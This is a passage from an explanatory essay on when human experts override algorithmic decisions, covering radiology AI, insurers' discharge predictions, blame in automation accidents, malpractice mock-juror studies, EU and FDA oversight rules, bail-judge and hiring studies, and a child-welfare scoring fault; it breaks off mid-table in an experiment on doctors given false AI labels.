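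In all three departments, the AI disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers watched. The radiologists first became less certain, because they couldn't tell why the AI disagreed. Their next steps differed between departments.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the AI showed** | Circles on possible nodules (small growths) | Shapes on areas it classed as malignant | An age, such as 11 years 8 months |
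| **What the radiologist could check** | A detailed 3D scan with adjustable contrast, and earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images and health records | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| **Workload** | High | Over 100 patients a day, at under three minutes each | Seven or eight a day, among 40–50 other diagnoses |
| **Usual response to disagreement** | Investigate, and often revise the diagnosis | Glance at the marked area and dismiss it | Look at the same images again and keep the first answer |

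Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's answers. When the tool marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in on it and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether it continued as a blood vessel or stopped abruptly, as a nodule would. They also changed the contrast to judge its density and looked for it on the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist investigated three unexpected marks in this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices". By examining the scans, the radiologists could find out whether a mark was correct, even though they never found out why the AI had made it.

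The breast radiologists had less time and had learned from years of false alarms to expect little from their tool. Their hardest task was judging whether an abnormality was malignant, and the tool helped little with that because it marked a shape on the image without explaining why. The lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, so a tool that showed them where to look was more useful. The bone-age radiologists were also under pressure to work quickly and had little to investigate with. Their software filled in the report with its own figure, precise to the month, while they had been trained to judge in whole years.

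The breast radiologists constantly rejected the AI's answers, both good and bad, because they had no practical way to tell them apart. A simple count of overrides would misleadingly suggest that they had the most control of all. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when experts accept or ignore a machine without reflection, the arrangement is close to automation, whatever the hospital calls it. That description fits experts who accept everything better than the breast radiologists, who were in effect working without the machine.

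The study doesn't show which department made the best diagnoses, because the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to patients. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore their tool. Time, the available evidence and the usefulness of the tool all differed across the three departments, so the study also can't show which of these mattered most.

One common proposal is to build tools that explain their recommendations. *Critical Engagement*, a 2025 paper on the value of transparent AI in healthcare, argues that doctors need to understand how a model reached its recommendation to engage with it critically and improve their own practice. Explanations would probably have helped the bone-age radiologists. Their tool could have shown which parts of the X-ray most influenced its result, but the hospital had not set this up. Explanations take time to read, though, and the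 breast department had no time to spare. Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but the lung radiologists got value from it by spending more time on each case. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that managers who expect faster work may pressure staff to skip the checks that make the tool useful.

### Insurers' predicted discharge dates

A manager can also discourage overrides directly by setting a target. The best-known example involves nH Predict, an algorithm from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It predicts how long a patient leaving hospital will need care, for instance in a nursing home, by comparing them with millions of earlier patients. Many of the patients it assesses have Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of the federal health insurance for older people. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted date, they have to leave or pay for their own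 care.

In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later narrowed the margin to 1%. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. UnitedHealth has said that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions and that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need.

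Suppose a case manager has 50 patients whose predicted stays average 20 days, for a total of 1,000 days. If the 1% target applies to the whole caseload, the manager can add only ten days overall. Two patients who each need another week would take 14, so the manager would have to cut four days from other patients' stays. The manager could still override any single prediction, but could not correct a general tendency to predict stays that are too short. Dietvorst and colleagues' volunteers were happy with a two-point limit on their changes, and the limit did little harm because they knew nothing that the model didn't. A limit could do more harm when the expert is a case manager, who may know, for example, that a patient lives alone up three flights of stairs.

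A class action followed the report. As Payerchin describes in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, the plaintiffs accused the company of using a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients, and the suit could cover thousands of people in 21 states. They allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, a figure that Zachary (2026) repeats in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*. The figure covers only denials that were appealed, though many people have mistaken it for the algorithm's error rate. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be much lower than 90%. Even so, the company's own staff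 would have failed to correct the 18 denials that were reversed.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the case depends largely on whether people or an algorithm made them. In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about nH Predict. In late September the insurance critic Wendell Potter described the case as one of the most important in American health insurance (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, 2026). The court had not yet made a finding on how the company used the algorithm.

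Several states now require a person to make such decisions. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not replace the professional's judgment. Medicare Advantage falls mainly under federal rules, which also require insurers to consider the individual patient and to have a suitable professional review a denial on medical grounds.

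These laws require a qualified person to sign the denial, but they set no minimum time for reviewing it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system called PxDx to deny over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the reviews took place after treatment. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further than California's by requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A 1.2-second review could hardly meet those requirements, but a regulator would find it harder to detect a target of the kind STAT described, because each denial would look like an independent judgment.

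*AI in Medicine* (GMJ News, 2026) reports the physician Frances Mei Hardin's argument that insurers' requirements, paperwork and productivity measures were wearing away doctors' judgment long before algorithms arrived. That seems right, and it suggests that removing the algorithm would not by itself give the case manager more freedom, because the targets would remain. The algorithm adds a precise number for each patient, which makes it easy to count how often the case manager departs from it.

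### Blame without control

People who have little control over a system may still take the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator of an automated system takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generators, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because their instruments suggested there was too much water. Early headlines blamed human error, although the operators had made a reasonable inference from misleading instruments, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that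 set off the accident.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 was over the Atlantic when its speed sensors froze and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. The manufacturer already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

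Elish argues that the rules left nobody but the pilots to blame, not that the pilots made no mistakes. Under American regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If it hands over as designed and the plane then crashes, the software has officially worked and only the pilot can have failed. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

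Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation had identified the cause. On this account, operators are most likely to be blamed after a sudden, public accident in which they seemed able to intervene.

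Her article discusses one such accident, in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who was looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This is a mixed case because the driver had a duty to watch the road, but the company had more control over whether the car would brake. These case studies can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person, since Elish chose them to illustrate the pattern.

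### Malpractice and disagreement with AI

Experiments with mock jurors give a rough idea of how blame might work in medicine. In November 2026 Bettelheim reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that doctors who overrule AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the underlying research in the journal NEJM AI in May 2025, and Brown University describes the design in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

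More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed something on a scan and whom the patient's side was suing. In one case it was bleeding in the brain, and in the other a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants heard about AI. In the brain case, the share who sided against the radiologist was:

| What participants heard | Sided against the radiologist |
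|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with a correct AI. The six-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that a doctor gains protection just by agreeing with the AI. The rise to 73% is too large to attribute to chance. Figures on the AI's errors also helped radiologists who had disagreed with it, probably because participants no longer assumed that its warnings must be right.

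The radiologist had made the same mistake in every version, but the AI's warning gave participants a reason to think it was avoidable. Their reasoning makes some sense, since a doctor who ignores a correct warning may well have been careless. But nobody sues over the many false alarms that the same doctor rightly dismissed, so jurors see only the warnings that turned out to be correct.

This could affect a doctor's decisions. Suppose the software flags 1,000 brain scans that a radiologist thinks are normal, and the radiologist is right about 980 of them. If the radiologist dismisses every flag, 20 patients go untreated. If all 20 sue and juries decide as the participants did, the radiologist loses about 15 cases, compared with 11 without AI. If the radiologist instead orders another scan for everyone, there are no lawsuits, but 980 people have a scan they didn't need. Ordering the scans may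 be the better policy, since they find 20 bleeds. But the radiologist would have the same legal reason to order them if they found only one bleed, because patients and insurers pay for the extra scans. Bernstein, who worries about this kind of defensive medicine, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* of "biases that are incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI".

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment that used the same hypothetical case. When the radiologist had read the brain scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A hospital could therefore partly protect its doctors by giving them time for a second reading, which the breast radiologists lacked.

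The experiments used hypothetical cases, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Few court decisions have yet dealt with AI in radiology. But doctors act on what they fear a jury will do, and the experiments give them some reason for that fear. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. Their explanation, close to Elish's, is that people think the human operator controls the technology.

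The American Medical Association has proposed a framework that divides liability for harm from clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets contract clauses that protect vendors from paying, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In November 2026 it also called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients, as *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reported. Such a shield would help a doctor who followed a wrong AI, but not the radiologist in the mock trials, who had disagreed with an AI that was right. If the law protected doctors only when they followed the AI, following it would become even safer for them legally. To leave doctors free to disagree, a shield would also have to cover those who overruled the AI for sound reasons that they wrote down at the time.

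### Legal duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act defines human oversight in more detail than most laws. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

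The Act's terms "authority" and "support" come closest to addressing the problem of effective control. A hospital that gave its radiologists three minutes per scan, or an insurer that disciplined staff for departing from a prediction, might struggle to argue that it had provided either. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, and courts have not yet decided how far "support" extends.

The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to no later than 2 December 2027 and the second to no later than 2 August 2028.

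American law also considers a doctor's ability to check software, but to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. Since 2016, software that advises clinicians has been exempt if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, asks developers to explain the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption, so tools like those in the three radiology departments still need FDA clearance.

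The exemption depends on whether a clinician could review the basis for a recommendation, and developers can meet this condition with good documentation. The employer determines whether a clinician with a full waiting room will read that documentation, and the FDA does not regulate employers in this respect.

### Whether accountability is worth some accuracy

People who defend human decisions can accept that experts sometimes make an algorithm's answers worse and still argue that accuracy isn't all that matters. A person can listen to an objection, give reasons and face consequences for a bad decision. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. On this view, a hospital might fairly accept a few more errors to have someone who answers for each diagnosis.

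The counter-reply is that patients bear the errors that come with the doctor's agency. In the invented example of 100 scans, the software alone diagnosed 80 correctly and the doctor with the software diagnosed 76, so four more patients would get a wrong diagnosis. Few of them would take much comfort from knowing that a person had made it, and they probably didn't agree to accept more errors so that the doctor could have more agency.

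For diagnosis, the counter-reply seems stronger. Whether a patient has cancer is a matter of fact, and most patients care far more about a correct answer than about who gives it. Coverage decisions also involve a judgment about how much care a patient should get, so a patient has good reason to want someone who will listen. Even there, the argument for accountability supports giving experts control only if they can use it. A patient can blame a case manager who can't realistically depart from the predicted date, but that case manager hasn't really made the decision.

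Accountability also doesn't have to rest with the person using the software. The manufacturer answered for the Therac-25, and a hospital or developer could similarly answer for diagnostic software. Compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for a hearing before the decision takes effect, especially for a patient about to lose a nursing-home bed. An insurer could provide that hearing through a quick appeal to a doctor who has time to read the file and no target to meet. This would take far fewer doctors than carefully reviewing every case, but it would help only the patients who appealed.

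## Do experts override at the right moments? Courts, hiring, retail and child protection

Even experts with the time and security to overrule an algorithm improve decisions only if they overrule it mainly when it is wrong. Supporters of expert control expect professionals to do this because they have information about a case that the algorithm lacks. Critics expect them to add more mistakes than they remove. Laboratory experiments can't settle the dispute, because volunteers rarely have such information. Judges, hiring managers, merchants and child-welfare workers often do, and researchers have studied how they use algorithms in their ordinary work.

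### How many overrides have to be right

For yes-or-no decisions, a short formula gives the effect of overrides on accuracy. Let *r* be the share of all cases that the expert overrides, and *p* the share of those overrides in which the algorithm was wrong. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one, and rejecting a right one always gives the wrong one. So a share *rp* of cases goes from wrong to right, and a share *r*(1 − *p*) goes from right to wrong:

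change in accuracy = *rp* − *r*(1 − *p*) = *r*(2*p* − 1)

Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 cases with 90% accuracy, and an expert overrides 80 of them but is right in only 30. Then *r* is 0.08, *p* is 0.375, and accuracy falls by two percentage points to 88%. Overrides raise accuracy only if *p* is above one half.

The expert in this example corrected 30 of the algorithm's 100 mistakes (30%) and rejected 50 of its 900 right answers (5.6%). The expert was more than five times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but still lowered accuracy because there were nine times as many right answers. If the algorithm's error rate is *e*, overrides raise accuracy only when the expert is more than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e* times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. This threshold is 4 for an algorithm that is wrong in 20% of cases, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. An expert whose judgment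 stays the same may therefore improve the results of one algorithm but make those of a more accurate successor worse.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose the 80 overrides were bail decisions in which the algorithm recommended jail and the judge released the defendant. Thirty of the defendants behaved well and 50 broke the rules. If jailing someone needlessly is twice as bad as releasing someone who breaks the rules, the good overrides prevented 60 units of harm and the bad ones caused 50. The overrides did more good than harm, even though they reduced accuracy. With this weighting, such overrides are beneficial on balance if more than a third of them are right.

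### Private information and missing outcomes

Most firms still let managers override data-driven tools because the managers may have private information, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). A manager may learn in an interview why an applicant left three jobs in a year, and a judge may read that a defendant has threatened a witness. But experts also know many things that predict nothing, such as how a defendant looks, and they may not be able to tell which information is useful.

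Researchers find it hard to check whether experts override at the right moments, because an expert's decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. A court can see how released defendants behave, but not how detained defendants would have behaved if released. This is called the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the known outcome of a case.

Court records alone can't show whether a judge was right to detain defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, because they don't show what those defendants would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants with the same score. A judge detains 20 and releases 80, of whom eight break the rules, a misconduct rate of 10%. If 15 of the 20 detained defendants would also have broken the rules, the judge identified a riskier group, and following the algorithm would have raised the rate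 to 23%. If only two would have, the judge detained 18 people who would have followed the rules, and the rate would have been 10% either way.

An employer has a similar problem, because it never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they liked. People often left these jobs within months, so the study's main measure of a good hire was how long the worker stayed. New workers stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test, which suggests that it gave managers useful information.

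A manager made an "exception" each time they hired an applicant over one with a better rating. Managers had different applicants to choose from, so Hoffman and colleagues divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired over two greens, so the manager made two exceptions. If the manager had hired four yellows, each would have been hired over five greens, making 20 exceptions. The exception rate is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. The managers' actual average was 22%.

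Among 445 managers, those with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test scores. This suggests that managers didn't make exceptions only when they had good private information. If they had, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. These managers might have accepted shorter service in return for better work, but there was no sign of this at the firms that measured hourly output.

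The study suggests that many overrides came from bias or mistakes, but it didn't randomly assign some managers to make more exceptions. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so they couldn't distinguish a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down from one who had rejected them. And because the study compares managers, it doesn't show that most individual exceptions were wrong. A firm could reasonably limit exceptions instead of banning them, so that managers would have to save them for the applicants they felt surest about.

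### Bail judges and the minority who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or free. In this city they could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. Comparing the judges with an algorithm is therefore fairer here than in most settings, because both can be measured against the same goal.

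The algorithm scored each defendant from facts such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

To get round the selective labels problem, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released nearly everyone with a low score, the researchers could use those defendants' behaviour to estimate how all low-scoring defendants would behave. When no judge was that lenient, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

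They could then estimate the misconduct that would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Without matching release rates, a strict judge might seem to predict well just by locking up more people. When the rates match, for each person the judge detains whom the algorithm would have released, the judge releases another it would have detained. The judge does better than the algorithm if the people detained in these swaps are riskier than the people released.

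Most judges did not override the algorithm at the right moments. Their choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Because the city released 83% of defendants, this is about 20 extra cases of misconduct for every 1,000 defendants. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

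Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. If both figures were exact, the rate among detained defendants would have been only about 9% had they been released, lower than among those the judges did release. The estimate is too uncertain to establish that the detained defendants were lower risk, but it gives no sign that judges were detaining the higher-risk people.

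The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues and were no more experienced. Judges with a background in law enforcement were less likely to be among them, and no other characteristic clearly predicted performance.

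The better and worse judges treated the facts the algorithm used in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it did not use, including details in a report they received. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They gave too little weight to warnings that did predict it, such as a threat to a victim.

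The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release faced a new charge of serious violence, they released fewer unrelated defendants. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The earlier case was private information in the sense that the algorithm had no data on it, but it was irrelevant to the next defendant.

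Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are usually too imprecise to identify how well an individual judge performs, even with several years of records, so it would be hard for a court to let only its best judges override. Training may be more practical. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A court could teach judges which facts outside the algorithm are worth considering, although nobody yet knows whether weaker judges would improve.

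### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to favour judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. The researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the tool's output in each case. They calculated the recommendation in every case, so they could count disagreements even when the judge hadn't seen it. The counts come from Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 version:

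| | Judge did not see the tool's output | Judge saw the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose bail, judge chose release | 195 | 162 |
| Tool chose release, judge chose bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Share of cases with disagreement** | **30.1%** | **24.5%** |

Judges who saw the recommendation moved slightly towards it. The researchers used random assignment to get round the selective labels problem and test whether decisions improved. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants and the judge releases 750 in each. Without the tool, 600 of those released stay out of trouble and 150 don't. With the tool, 620 do and 130 don't. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. So if the judge releases 20 more of them with the tool, 20 fewer must be facing needless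 bail. Adding the 20 fewer releases that end in trouble, the judge makes 40 fewer mistakes, even though nobody knows how many defendants in either group paid bail needlessly.

In the real trial, the tool made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy. The researchers also calculated the best and worst results the tool could have produced by deciding alone. It would have required needless bail more often than the judges did. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again, the judges' decisions were better than the tool's would have been. Below that ratio, the data can't show which was better.

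This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, while the Wisconsin researchers let the tool follow its own stricter policy. In cases where the judge didn't see its output, the tool would have required cash bail from 36% of defendants, while the judge required it from 25%. A tool can rank people well by risk but recommend bail too often because officials set its threshold too low. Judges who override such a tool may be correcting a policy they consider too harsh, even if they are no better at predicting who will offend. The county could address this by raising the threshold.

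The Wisconsin figures are also interim, covering 1,891 cases, or about 40% of the full trial. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, which was harsher than the judge too. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, so its result is weak evidence of what current systems would do.

Decisions in other courts seem to have changed little too. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds that these tools have changed pretrial rulings and sentences only modestly, if at all.

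### When judges think about blame

Whether judges follow or override a recommendation depends on more than what they know about the defendant. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if a defendant they release later offends.

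Elections can push judges the other way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. An approaching election tells judges nothing new about defendants, so a court that counts overrides to see how much judges trust its algorithm may be measuring their fear of bad publicity.

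### Merchants and prices

Some of the most encouraging evidence for overrides comes from retail, where the spare-parts merchants raised profits by changing an algorithm's forecasts. Retailers can run such experiments more easily than courts, since they can let the algorithm decide for some products and the merchant for others. Without an experiment, they face the selective labels problem too. If a merchant orders only ten brake pads and sells them all, the shop doesn't know how many more it could have sold.

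Orders and prices are also numbers, so a merchant can change them by a little or a lot, whereas a judge can only choose between release and detention. The formula for yes-or-no decisions therefore doesn't apply to merchants. Suppose a merchant makes 100 changes, of which 40 save £50 each and 60 waste £20 each. The merchant gains £2,000 and loses £1,200, for a net gain of £800, even though most of the changes were wrong. A merchant can therefore increase profit through a few large corrections, such as stocking up before a local garage opens, as long as the other changes are small.

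Larger retailers give merchants much less to decide. At Zalando, a European online retailer, algorithms set the prices of the vast majority of products, and managers look for prices to override, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues. Managers who step in only when something looks odd may choose their overrides better than people who examine every item, but may miss errors that look normal. The average gain at one chain of spare-parts shops can't show which effect is larger.

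### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The strongest evidence that professionals can catch an algorithm's mistakes comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that searched government records and gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker could still reject it with a supervisor's approval.

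A software fault made some database queries return zero when a family did have a relevant history, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some cases. Most of the errors were small, but a few were large. The county later recalculated the scores, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Its data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

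The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Yet they didn't follow the scores blindly:

| What the worker saw | What the correct score would have been | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
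| A score of 11–15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| A "mandatory" label | Any score | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |

When a score was middling, workers were about twice as likely to investigate if it was too low than if it wasn't. In cases that should have been labelled "mandatory", they were about equally likely to investigate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of cases wrongly labelled "mandatory", not much below the 66% for all cases with that label.

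The main weakness of this evidence is that it treats the recalculated score as the truth, although that score was also only a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what investigators found. Among cases with a displayed score of 11–15, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. This suggests the workers had found families who needed help. But nobody visited the families whose cases the workers rejected, so the study can't show how many of those families also needed help.

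The workers had several advantages over the bail judges. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records, which still showed the correct history. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that workers who start after a tool is introduced might not do as well.

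The mistakes in Allegheny were also easier to spot. When software wrongly reports that a family has no history, anyone who opens the file can see the error. The bail algorithm was working as designed. Its mistakes concerned people who later behaved differently from others with similar records, and often nothing in the file revealed them. The Allegheny study is therefore good evidence that experts can protect people from broken software, but weaker evidence that they can improve on software that works.

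### Asking experts for information instead of an answer

If experts have useful information but use it badly, an organisation could ask them for the information and let a formula make the decision. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* suggests one reason overrides go wrong. It hypothesises that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. They would then change its prediction too much when they have no extra information and too little when they have important information.

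*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that firms ask experts how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information only the expert has, instead of asking for the expert's own forecast. In an invented example, a shop normally sells 100 units a week, and its algorithm correctly predicts this. A planner thinks the normal figure is 80, but also knows that a promotion will add 40 sales next week.

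| | Algorithm | Planner's own forecast | Average of the two | Algorithm plus planner's adjustment | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Week with promotion | 100 | 120 | 110 | 140 | 140 |

The planner's forecast of 120 combines useful knowledge of the promotion with a mistake about normal sales, and the firm can't separate the two from that figure alone. If the firm asks for the adjustment instead, the planner answers "40" and the mistake never enters the calculation. The paper proves in a simplified mathematical model that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error.

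The method depends on experts knowing what the algorithm already takes into account. A planner who adds 40 sales for Christmas counts Christmas twice if the algorithm has already allowed for it. The radiologists who treated the AI's score as independent evidence seem to have made a similar mistake.

A firm or court could also check where its experts' judgments are worth using. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for cases that the algorithm can't tell apart and test whether experts can. Suppose 200 loan applicants look the same to a bank's algorithm, and a loan officer thinks 100 of them are safe. To test the officer's judgment, the bank would have to lend to all 200. If 5% of the "safe" applicants later default, compared with 15% of the others, the officer knows something useful about this kind of applicant. If the rates are equal, the bank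 has no reason to let the officer change the algorithm's answer.

Neither method would have been a good replacement for the workers' freedom to override the score in Allegheny County. The score was supposed to include a family's history, so a worker who reported only what the algorithm lacked would have left that history out. The workers caught the fault because they could judge the whole case and reject the score.

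## Do doctors notice when the machine is wrong?

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a score was too low, because they could compare it with the family's records. Doctors can usually check the software's answer against the scan or the patient, and hospitals that let them overrule the software count on them to make that check.

People who have some control over an algorithm tend to trust it more, as the pathologists who used SMILY did. Supporters of expert control count this as a gain. Critics reply that trust helps only when the software is right, because a doctor who simply trusts it more will also accept more of its wrong answers. Researchers can test whether doctors notice wrong answers by giving them advice that the researchers know is false.

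### False labels on sixty patients

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments of this kind with 223 people, recruited through a website for online studies, who said they were doctors. On average they reported more than ten years' experience. Each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug still under development. Before each decision, the screen showed whether an AI had supposedly labelled the patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to the drug. The doctor learned immediately after deciding whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each label from 0 to 100.

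The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%, so the researchers counted 50 as the correct rating. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
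| Working drug: effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
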